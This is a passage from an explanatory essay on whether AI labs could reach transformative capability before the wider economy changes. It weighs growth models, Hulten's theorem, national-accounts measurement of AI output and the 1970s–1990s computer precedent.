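*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a different argument for this view, while accepting that labs might automate their own research completely. It argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most jobs. Learning more from each example would not help where no examples exist. Simulations would not solve the problem either, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at work they don't yet understand. If so, a lab with superb AI researchers would still have to deploy its models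 in hospitals, factories and offices before they became transformative.

Erdil and colleagues are more hopeful about simulation. They expect richer and more varied practice tasks to produce generally capable agents, which could then keep learning from real work. With better practice tasks, a lab can rely less on the wider economy to teach its models ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett's company is therefore trying to remove one of the obstacles to automating AI research before ordinary work.

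Even if the same system were the first that could do both research and office work, the lab that trained it would probably use it fully before other employers did. Erdil and Barnett expect earlier waves of automation to have changed the economy by then, but that would require firms to have widely adopted the earlier systems.

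## The view that people and institutions set the pace

The waves of automation that Erdil and Barnett describe depend on firms adopting each generation of AI soon after it appears. People who hold the slow-adoption view doubt that firms will adopt AI that quickly, no matter how fast its capabilities improve.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of and expect it to spread much as earlier tools did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They expect AI's transformative economic and social effects to take decades. This is their median outcome, and they give no probabilities.

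Proponents of this view separate stages that people tend to lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads. In an example from a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's spread across law firms is diffusion.

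Each stage has its own speed limit, and the economy benefits only after the last one. Suppose inventing a method takes 2 years, building a product takes 2 more, and spreading it through an industry takes another 15. Making invention ten times faster would cut the total from 19 years to a little over 17. Narayanan adds in his slides on the essay that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

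A lab could still have a transformative capability first, because automated AI research speeds up invention. The 2025 essay does conflict with the labs-first view, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in capability, and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a nonprofit research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will limit the pace of society's transformation more than capabilities will.

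Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who point to an obstacle without asking whether it could be reduced. For example, someone may respond to the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases by saying that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask whether regulators and researchers could make the trials faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. The delay therefore depends partly on policy. This also weakens any forecast of decades based on how long earlier technologies took, since governments and firms could remove some of the obstacles if the gains were large enough.

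They take the prospect of automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on it, but most of those forecasts use a different model of progress from theirs, so they want to test the claims and get early warning of AI's effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on the easily verified tasks that most existing tests use. If they are right, a forecaster who extrapolates from easily verified tasks will expect automated research too early. But the gap can widen while performance improves on both kinds of task, so it does not by itself show that automated open-ended research is far off. The team plans to repeat its own tests of open-ended research as models improve. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

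### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, make the argument more mathematically. They treat the economy as a large set of necessary tasks, which they call "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output, much as the ovens limited the pizzeria. Their main value for the elasticity of substitution is also 0.5.

Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the firm gains nothing at first. It gains in later years because machines improve faster than people. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation had stopped in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks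 they already did, US private business would have lost all of its growth in total factor productivity since then.

They first work out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while nothing else changed. At an elasticity of 0.5, the answer is

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − those tasks' share of GDP)

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP and, by one estimate, cognitive labor accounts for about a third. The table gives the gain in GDP at three elasticities.

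| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labor (33% of GDP) | 14% | 50% | 238% |

A 50% gain is small for infinite productivity, but over a decade it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth. The 50% gain is also based on displaced workers doing nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, output would double at the same elasticity. Gains rise steeply as automation nears completion, and output would be 20 times higher with 95% of the economy's tasks automated in this way.

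### Where the 4% and 19% come from

In the full model, automation develops over time. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and automation helps produce more ideas. Growth therefore speeds up for at least 75 years, but so slowly that, starting from 2020, output per person is only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060.

Those figures depend on several assumptions:

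- Machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These shares come from asking ChatGPT.
- People's productivity at a given task grows 0.5% a year, and machines' productivity grows 5 points faster at the start of the simulation.
- Ideas get harder to find. To keep the stock of ideas growing at a steady rate, spending on research has to grow three times as fast as the stock.
- Automation proceeds together in research and in the production of goods.

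Jones and Tonetti call ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks were automated the key weak link in their results. If tasks had been automated half as fast as estimated, their figure for machines' advantage in private business would fall from 6.1 points a year to 1.2. They labeled this version of the paper "very preliminary" and warned that its numbers would change.

The figures depend much less on whether AI can eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti modelled three cases: people always keep 3% of tasks, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines take over every task by some date. The three paths are almost the same for 75 years. The results for the next few decades depend mainly on how fast automation spreads, which the model bases largely on the past.

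### The labs-first reply

Someone who holds the labs-first view, that AI research could be automated before most other work, can accept all the arithmetic and still object that the model cannot represent this scenario. The model assumes that research uses the same mix of inputs as everything else, so AI researchers cannot be automated before electricians. The calculation that perfect software would add 2% to GDP also leaves out the software that matters most here, programs that improve AI and so enable it to take over other tasks.

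The other objection is that the calibration covers 1950 to 2023, when machines helped researchers measure and calculate, but people chose nearly all the experiments and interpreted the results. Data from those decades are weak evidence of what happens when AI does much of that work too. Automation at frontier labs has already gone further, if METR is right to attribute about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI. That estimate is uncertain, and Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

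Some critics accept the model's structure but expect automation to come sooner. In Jones's fastest scenario, the whole economy improves at the pace of computer chips and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by an investor who heard Jones speak, predicts annual growth of at least 30% by then.

### What the economists answer

Jones and Tonetti have partly answered the complaint about old data. The March 2026 version of their paper drops the 4% and 19% from its headline results and reports two calibrations instead. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fast, growth explodes and income becomes infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. Even a sharp break with the past therefore takes decades. Jones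 and Tonetti have not answered the objection about averaging, because their fast calibration speeds up the whole economy together, whereas in the labs-first view research speeds up first. They reissued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026.

Research has weak links of its own. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In a model by Benjamin Jones of Northwestern, making the machines used in research 1% more productive speeds up progress by a percentage equal to their share of the research budget. If that share is 40%, machines that are 10% more productive speed up progress by about 4%. The share falls as the machines improve, unless they also take over new tasks, so progress has a ceiling for any fixed set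 of automated tasks.

This argument could defeat the labs-first view, but only if the tasks AI cannot yet do are important and stay out of its reach for long. In *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a middle position, expecting AI to make research much easier and to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

Other economists accept that AI capabilities are improving rapidly and argue only that the economic effects will be delayed. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4–5%, which would already be massive. Their position is compatible with the labs-first view if "transformative" refers to what AI can do.

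Charles Jones has also helped to model much faster change. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Jones has worked for Anthropic since June 30, 2026, on leave from Stanford, according to the author note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of one of his journal articles. He had finished the article before the company contacted him.

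The projections of 4% more output by 2040 and 15% growth a year by 2030 differ largely because the modelers assume different paces of automation. Such models calculate how a given pace would affect the economy but provide little independent evidence about what the pace will be, so the 4% figure is a poor reason to reject the labs-first view.

### Where the three views part

The slow-adoption view contradicts the labs-first view only if human and institutional limits also slow research inside the labs. If those limits only delay the spread of a finished system, both views can be right, because a lab could have the capability long before the economy changes. Under the broad-automation view, there would be no such gap.

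The disagreement comes down to five questions. The table gives each view's typical answers, but a person can hold one view on some questions and another on the rest.

| Question | Labs-first view | Broad-automation view | Slow-adoption view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would national statistics give warning of a transformative capability? | No, AI labs are too small a part of the economy | Yes, automation of ordinary work would show up first | Not reliably, since they record effects, which come well after the capability |
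| How much does AI speed up AI research before it can do the whole job? | Several times over, even with limited compute | Modestly, because the remaining tasks hold research back | Only as much as the slowest human or physical step allows |
| Do AI's failures in ordinary firms predict failure at AI research? | Mostly not, because labs can check and correct much of their own work | Yes, because both need long and varied projects | Yes, to the extent that research is open-ended |
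| Can research keep accelerating without the wider economy? | Yes, for long enough to produce a transformative capability | Probably not, because AI also needs practice at ordinary work | Doubtful, unless AI masters open-ended research too |
| How soon after a breakthrough in a lab would the economy change? | Within months or a few years | It would already have changed a great deal | Over decades, unless institutions adapt faster than they have in the past |

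## Whether national productivity figures would show a speed-up inside AI labs

If an AI lab doubled its productivity next year and nothing else in the economy changed, national productivity growth would rise by a small fraction of a percentage point. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, gives a rough ceiling on that increase. Official statistics would probably record even less because of how they treat research.

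### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved that national TFP growth is a weighted sum of TFP growth in every industry. The formula in Hulten (1978), *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, is

national TFP growth = sum over all industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (industry's TFP growth)

An industry's sales divided by GDP are its *Domar weight*, after the economist Evsey Domar, who proposed the measure in 1961.

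An industry's productivity gain is weighted by its sales, even though GDP counts only value added (sales minus what the industry buys from other industries), because the gain applies to everything the industry produces. Suppose millers sell $40 of flour to bakers, and bakers sell $100 of bread to households. GDP is $100, of which millers add $40 and bakers $60. If bakers learn to make 1% more bread from the same flour and labor, households get an extra $1 of bread and GDP rises by 1%. That matches the bakers' sales weight of 1 (their sales divided by GDP), whereas their value-added weight of 0.6 would predict a rise of only 0.6%. If the millers improve by 1% instead, the extra flour is worth 40 cents and GDP rises by 0.4%.

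The two weights add up to 1.4. Hulten explains that the sum can exceed one because one industry's extra output is partly another's extra input, so a gain in milling raises the output of bread as well as flour.

The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which every input earns what it adds to output, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. Then workers and machines are already used where they add the most value, and moving a few of them after a small improvement gains nothing extra. AI labs fit these assumptions badly. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, a lab with few rivals can charge well above cost, and competitors can copy its ideas without paying. The theorem therefore gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate for labs.

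### A doubling of productivity at Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of US GDP. The theorem uses logarithmic growth rates, so a doubling counts as the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. If Anthropic got twice as much output from the same staff, chips and other inputs, national TFP would rise by about 0.2% × 0.69, or 0.14%. Allowing for rounding, this would add at most about 0.15 percentage points to growth, spread over however long the doubling took.

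That effect would be too small to detect in the published figures. The revision to third-quarter labor productivity growth, from 3.6% to 4.9%, was almost nine times as large. Doubling the pace of Anthropic's research would also add less to national productivity than doubling the whole company's productivity, because the company also serves customers.

But the ceiling rises with revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the figure a year earlier, although growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The table applies the theorem to larger revenues, whether earned by one lab or several, with GDP held at its present level.

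| Annual revenue | Domar weight | Gain in national TFP if productivity doubles | Gain if productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.46% |
| $340 billion | 1% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| $680 billion | 2% | 1.4% | 4.6% |

If a lab with ten times Anthropic's present revenue doubled that revenue within a year, the increase would be hard to miss in national productivity figures, provided statisticians recorded all of it. Labs are therefore too small to matter to those figures in 2026, but may not be by 2030.

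### How the accounts record research

National productivity figures would not show all of a speed-up inside AI labs, because most of a lab's research has no price. The lab uses the results in its own next model instead of selling them.

National accounts count the research an AI lab does for its own use as investment. International standards adopted this treatment in 2008, and the United States followed in a 2013 revision that also raised its GDP figures for earlier decades, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* recounts. But because the research isn't sold, statisticians have to value it largely by what it cost. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research both this year and next, and AI doubles the number of useful discoveries in the second year. The accounts would show $10 billion of research output from $10 billion of inputs in each year, so recorded productivity would not change.

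In-house research is part of a lab's output, so a strict calculation would give Anthropic a weight somewhat above the 0.2% used in the example. The extra weight would make little difference, because the recorded productivity of in-house research can hardly grow.

If the research produces a much better model and the lab uses it only internally, there is still nothing to record. Once the lab sells access, revenue appears in the accounts, but a better model at the same price raises measured output only if statisticians adjust the price for quality, which they do cautiously. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) reports that quality-adjusted price declines of 20–30% a year already count as outliers in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors, and estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI services falls about 94% a year. Free chatbots bring in no revenue, so revenue-based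 measures leave out their output.

Spending on AI is far easier to record than the results of research. Investment in data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that in November the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because businesses had invested more in AI infrastructure and software. A server counts as investment when a company buys it, whether or not it contributes to a discovery. If researchers used those servers to make discoveries twice as fast, GDP would not change until customers bought something better.

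### Measuring AI output by quality

Korinek and McKelvey's paper, published by the Bank of Canada, estimates what AI output would be with a much fuller adjustment for quality. Anton Korinek also works at Anthropic's research institute but did this work in other roles.

Korinek and McKelvey start from the electricity that US data centers use, convert it into hours of work by AI chips, and price those hours at rental rates. This method puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing output grew faster, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more calculation per dollar. Almost no data exist on how companies divide this computing, so they assume that half serves customers and half goes to research and training.

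For the half that serves customers, they tracked the cheapest available model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token, roughly a word fragment, fell about 97% a year. But models' answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer fell by only 94%, or 16-fold. For research and training, they assumed that each year better methods triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. On these assumptions, quality-adjusted AI output grew about 24-fold in 2024 and again in 2025, while spending grew about 2.4-fold each year.

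If all of that improvement had passed straight into the economy's final products, it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound, and they do not claim that the error in today's headline figures is large. The true figure is probably far lower, because a model that gets twice as many benchmark questions right does not make an insurer's claims department twice as productive, and many people use powerful models for simple tasks. The blog Conversable Economist (2026), summarizing their work, notes that GDP already includes spending on AI computing, so the dispute is about improvements in quality.

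Their index would also be slow to show faster research. The threefold annual gain for research and training is a fixed rate from a 2024 study, so that part of the index would be the same even if labs doubled their pace. The price of AI services could reflect the change, but only after a lab released the better model. According to a newer Epoch AI estimate, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that decline sped up, it would be better evidence about the labs' pace than anything in the productivity releases, though cheaper chips and price competition also affect it.

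### Nvidia's missing income

Other researchers argue that GDP also leaves out some of the money. Goldman Sachs economists estimated the missing AI activity at $160 billion since 2022, according to Fortune (2025). They reasoned that a chip counts toward GDP only when someone buys a final product containing it, such as a laptop. By itself, that rule delays when the chip's value is counted but doesn't leave it out, because the laptop's price includes it.

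Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is the stronger case. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) attributes the value missing from GDP to the route Nvidia's chips take. Nvidia designs them in the United States, pays foreign contractors to manufacture them, and sells them abroad to server makers, who sell servers to American data centers. Suppose each chip costs $10,000 to manufacture, Nvidia charges the server maker $40,000, and the data center pays $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value. The GDP accounts add $50,000 for the data center's investment and subtract $50,000 for the import, which leaves zero. They should also add a $30,000 export, but they miss it because the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it and no foreign buyer paid separately for the design.

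The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, told Epoch AI that customs documents do not cover such sales. Nobody collects data on the transactions themselves, so Epoch AI used Nvidia's US operating income as a rough substitute for the missing value. It estimates that measured GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points too low. If Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace, the gap could approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028.

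Doubling productivity at Anthropic could add at most 0.15 points, half the size of an error of 0.3 points. The error is also a large-scale example of research paying off without the gains appearing in GDP. GDP counts Nvidia's spending on chip design as research investment but leaves out most of the income those designs later earn.

Gross domestic income offers a partial check on GDP. It adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, includes Nvidia's profits, and in theory equals GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that gross domestic income grew 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, against 4.3% for GDP. Income data have large errors of their own, so one quarter cannot rule out a gap of 0.3 points, but the figures show no sign that GDP is missing much more growth than that.

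### Where the theorem fails

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, illustrate the problem with Walmart and electricity generation, which each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Under the theorem, they are equally important, but losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage than losing the same share of Walmart. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output, compared with Baqaee and Farhi's corrected figure of 0.61%.

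The correction comes from the Domar weight itself, which moves during a large change. When oil became scarce, buyers could not easily replace it and spent a larger share of their income on it, so each further loss did more harm. A better approximation for large changes uses the average of the weight before and after:

gain in output ≈ average Domar weight × logarithm of the productivity gain

Suppose that an AI industry with a weight of 0.2% becomes ten times as productive. If its weight stays at 0.2%, output grows by about 0.46%. If AI becomes so cheap that its weight falls to 0.1%, output grows by only 0.35%. If customers use so much more AI that its weight rises to 2%, output grows by about 2.5%.

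Whether the weight rises or falls depends on whether AI complements or replaces other inputs. Baqaee and Farhi report that industries mostly complement each other, which limits the benefit when one of them improves, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model. Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI could be an exception because it may replace human labor itself. Semiconductors and the internet instead made people more productive, so the gains depended on how much people could do with them. If Korinek and McKelvey are right, the national effect of a much better model could be many times the estimate based on its developer's sales.

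That would still not give earlier warning. An unreleased model has no sales, and its weight can't grow until firms use it. Because the theorem fails for large changes, small lab revenues are a poor guide to AI's eventual importance, but a speed-up inside a lab is no easier to find in the accounts.

### Acemoglu's forecast

Hulten's theorem also underlies the best-known low forecast of AI's effect on productivity, made in 2024 by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), applies the theorem to tasks instead of industries. The productivity gain is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

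Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) lists the inputs to this estimate. AI could do tasks that account for 18–19% of wages, but only about one in four of those would be worth handing to AI, given its cost. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 suggested that AI cut the time for a task by about 27%, and labor receives roughly 65% of national income. The estimate is very small because it multiplies these fractions together.

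Anthropic used the same theorem in January 2026 and estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7–1.2 after allowing for failed tasks and bottlenecks. Its data came from conversations with Claude, in which Claude itself estimated that tasks went 9 to 12 times faster. This may overstate the gains, because the speed-ups are self-reported and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. The experiments that Acemoglu used may understate them, because they tested much older models.

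Adhikari attributes almost the whole difference to the time saved per task. That overstates it, since Anthropic also dropped the assumption that only one in four suitable tasks is worth automating, which alone makes a fourfold difference. Acemoglu's formula also uses the fraction of time saved, which is 0.9 for a tenfold speed-up and can never exceed 1, whereas Anthropic's uses the natural logarithm of the speed-up, which is 2.3 in the same case.

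Acemoglu's estimate assumes that AI affects the economy by reducing the cost of tasks. It does not model labs using AI to build better AI. If labs succeeded at this, AI could do more tasks, more of them would be worth automating, and the savings on each would be larger. The estimate is reasonable for what the AI of 2023 could add to the economy, but these changes would make it out of date. It provides little evidence about whether labs will produce much better AI.

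### How much flat productivity should change a forecast

In the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that people who work in AI can't reconcile what the technology can do with the economy staying normal. One reader replied that GDP is a trailing indicator. It can show that AI has already changed the economy, but nobody should expect it to predict a future change.

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after seeing some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. So evidence that is about equally likely under two explanations hardly changes their relative odds.

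To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose someone considers three situations equally likely: AI is speeding up little, it is speeding up only the work of labs, or it is already automating work across the economy. Productivity growth would average 2% a year in the first situation, 2.15% with a lab-only speed-up, and 4% with broad automation. Growth in any one year is normally distributed around that average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A year counts as flat if growth is below 3%.

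| Situation | Average growth | Chance of a flat year | Probability before | Probability after one flat year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant speed-up | 2% | 84% | 33% | 47% |
| Speed-up in labs only | 2.15% | 80% | 33% | 44% |
| Broad automation under way | 4% | 16% | 33% | 9% |

One flat year cuts the probability of broad automation from 33% to 9%, but it barely changes the relative probability of the other two situations. If each year were independent, it would take about 15 flat years in a row to make "no significant speed-up" twice as likely as a lab-only speed-up. Even 15 years is optimistic, because the example assumes that the statistics record the full 0.15 points.

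A flat year is weaker evidence against broad automation if the figures understate its effects, because of the productivity J-curve or unmeasured improvements in quality. If recorded growth under broad automation averaged only 3%, half of all years would be flat, and one flat year would leave the probability of broad automation at 23% instead of 9%.

US labor productivity grew 2.4% in the latest full year, which counts as flat by this definition. The third quarter's 4.9% counts as strong, but it covers only three months. A full year at that pace would be evidence for broad automation in the example, where almost nothing else produces strong growth. Real firms can raise output per hour by shedding surplus workers or adding equipment, and forecasters who expect the speed-up to come first inside AI labs also expect heavy spending on data centers. A strong year would therefore be weaker evidence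 of broad automation than the example implies.

The same flat year means something different to someone who holds the broad-automation view, that AI must automate ordinary work before it can replace researchers. On that view, if broad automation is unlikely to be under way, transformative AI, defined as a capability, is probably not close. This inference is valid, but it assumes that order of events, so it cannot be used to show that the order is right.

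## The precedent of the computer industry, 1970s to 1990s

The economist Robert Solow wrote in *We'd better watch out* (New York Times Book Review, 1987) that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," an observation economists call the Solow paradox. US companies had spent billions of dollars on computers, yet labor productivity growth fell from 3.4% a year in 1948–73 to 1.2% in 1979–97, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* (Issues in Science and Technology). Total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2% a year to 0.3% in 1979–94. Over the same decades, computers improved faster than almost any other product, so the companies that made them are a natural comparison for AI labs.

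### How fast computing improved

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) traces the cost of computing back to pencil and paper, comparing 253 devices by the cost of performing a standard set of computations. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

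Before the Second World War, computing improved by about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the rest of the economy. From 1945 to 1980, the cost of a computation fell by about 31% a year. After 1980, it fell by about 47% a year, so a dollar bought nearly twice as much computing each year as the year before.

Most of that acceleration came in the mid-1980s. The cost fell by about 19% a year from 1975 to 1985 and about 52% a year from 1985 to 1995. National labor productivity growth hardly changed, averaging 1.4% a year in 1974–90 and 1.6% in 1991–95. Proponents of the labs-first view expect a similar pattern from AI, with a large speed-up inside one industry and almost no change in national productivity growth. However, part of the faster fall in cost may be a measurement artifact, because Nordhaus had to switch to newer performance tests in about the mid-1980s.

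Official statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality. If a new model costs the same as the old one but does twice as much, they count the price as having halved. The government's index fell by about 21% a year relative to other prices from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's measure fell by 39–44%.

### From falling prices to national growth

Economists can also estimate an industry's TFP growth from price data. If chip prices fall steeply while wages and materials cost the same, chip makers must be getting more out of their inputs, or they would go out of business. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) used this method to estimate TFP growth in computer and chip making. Weak demand can also lower prices, but it would reduce profits too, and Intel's profit margin rose from 20% of sales in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99.

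They then weighted each industry's TFP growth by its sales relative to total output, as Hulten's theorem requires. The table gives their results for US business outside farming.

| Industry | Share of output, 1974–90 | TFP growth per year, 1974–90 | Points added to national TFP growth, 1974–90 | Points added, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer makers | 1.0% | 11.6% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Chip makers | 0.3% | 30.9% | 0.08 | 0.41 |
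| All other business | 99.0% | 0.21% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Total | – | – | 0.40 | 1.25 |

Chip makers' productivity grew 30.9% a year, doubling every two to three years, but this added less than a tenth of a percentage point to national growth. Computer and chip makers together accounted for half of all growth in total factor productivity (TFP), though they produced about 1.3% of output. Overall TFP growth was still low because the other 99% of business hardly improved.

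If both industries had improved twice as fast, national growth would have been only about 0.2 percentage points higher, a difference too small to detect in the annual figures. Computer makers alone had about five times the weight in the economy that Anthropic has today.

### The revival of 1995 to 2004

Productivity growth then increased sharply, and most economists attributed much of the increase to information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communication equipment. IT can raise labor productivity both because the firms that make it become more efficient and because the firms that use it have more equipment for each hour of work. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates the two effects separately.

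| Percentage points per year | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| From making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| From using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| From TFP growth in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| From everything else | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Making and using IT each added almost twice as much to growth after 1995 as before. Together, these increases explain about half of the 1.5-percentage-point acceleration in growth. Nearly all the rest came from faster total factor productivity growth in other industries, which may or may not have been related to computers.

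The table also makes Solow's remark look less puzzling. IT already accounted for about half of labor productivity growth from 1974 to 1995. Its contribution was in the statistics, but few people noticed it because growth from other sources was so weak.

Estimates of the effect vary. Oliner and Sichel compared their figures with those of Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who found that the use of computer hardware added 0.17 percentage points a year to output growth in 1974–95 and 0.36 in 1996–98. Oliner and Sichel's figures were 0.27 and 0.58. Jorgenson and Stiroh used a broader definition of output, which included the services of owner-occupied homes, and assumed that new equipment takes time to become productive. But both pairs found that the contribution had roughly doubled. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, Jorgenson traced the fall in IT prices to advances in semiconductors.

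Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that computers had helped only the industry that made them. He estimated that more efficient computer making explained the whole rise in trend productivity growth. After the government revised its GDP figures, he put the rise at 0.5 percentage points, of which computer making explained only 0.3.

Computers also seem to explain less of the later years of the revival than the early ones. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that industries' investment in IT was linked to changes in their productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000. In the early 2000s, the largest productivity gains tended to come in industries whose profits had fallen most, which suggests firms were cutting costs. CSIS gives a similar explanation for the recent rise in US productivity.

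After 2004, national productivity growth returned to its old rate, although computing kept getting cheaper. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the decline in the cost of computing did not slow until the mid-2010s, about a decade later. One reason for the gap is that production moved abroad. The share of US business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. Statisticians also often classify companies that design hardware but have it made elsewhere as wholesalers, so their output does not count as IT. A later form of this problem now keeps much of Nvidia's income out of GDP.

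### Why the gains took so long

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviews economists' most common explanations for the delay. The simplest is that computers, though they seemed to be everywhere, were only a small part of the economy's equipment. Oliner and Sichel had already concluded in 1994 that expectations were unrealistic and there was no puzzle. The stock of computer hardware grew about 17% a year in the early 1990s but generated only 1.4% of business income, so it added about 0.24 percentage points to annual growth (17% × 1.4%). In 1996–99, the stock grew 36% a year and generated 1.8% of income, which raised its contribution to about 0.6 points.

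Online shopping was a similar case. In 1999, when the internet dominated the business news, a generous estimate of online sales, including sales between businesses, was $135 billion. Oliner and Sichel assumed that selling online cut costs by 10%, as a comparison of book and CD prices suggested. That implied a saving of about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output.

Another explanation is that the gains arrived on time but statisticians missed them. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2023) takes the gap between Nordhaus's price series and the official one as a sign of substantial unmeasured progress. A rough calculation suggests that this could explain only a small part of the slowdown. If computer prices fell about 30 log points a year faster than the official index shows, the industry's real output grew about 30 log points a year faster too. With a weight of 1%, that would add 0.3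 points a year to national growth, whereas labor productivity growth had slowed by 2.2 points. Even 0.3 is probably too high, because a computer that calculates twice as fast is not usually worth twice as much to its owner. Triplett also lists the opposite suspicion, that the official indexes exaggerated the computer boom.

Poor measurement of services could hide more of the gains from computers, since services are a much larger part of the economy. If a bank's computers let customers withdraw cash at midnight, they gain, but the bank's recorded output may not change. However, services were also hard to measure before computers, so this can explain the productivity slowdown only if the errors grew.

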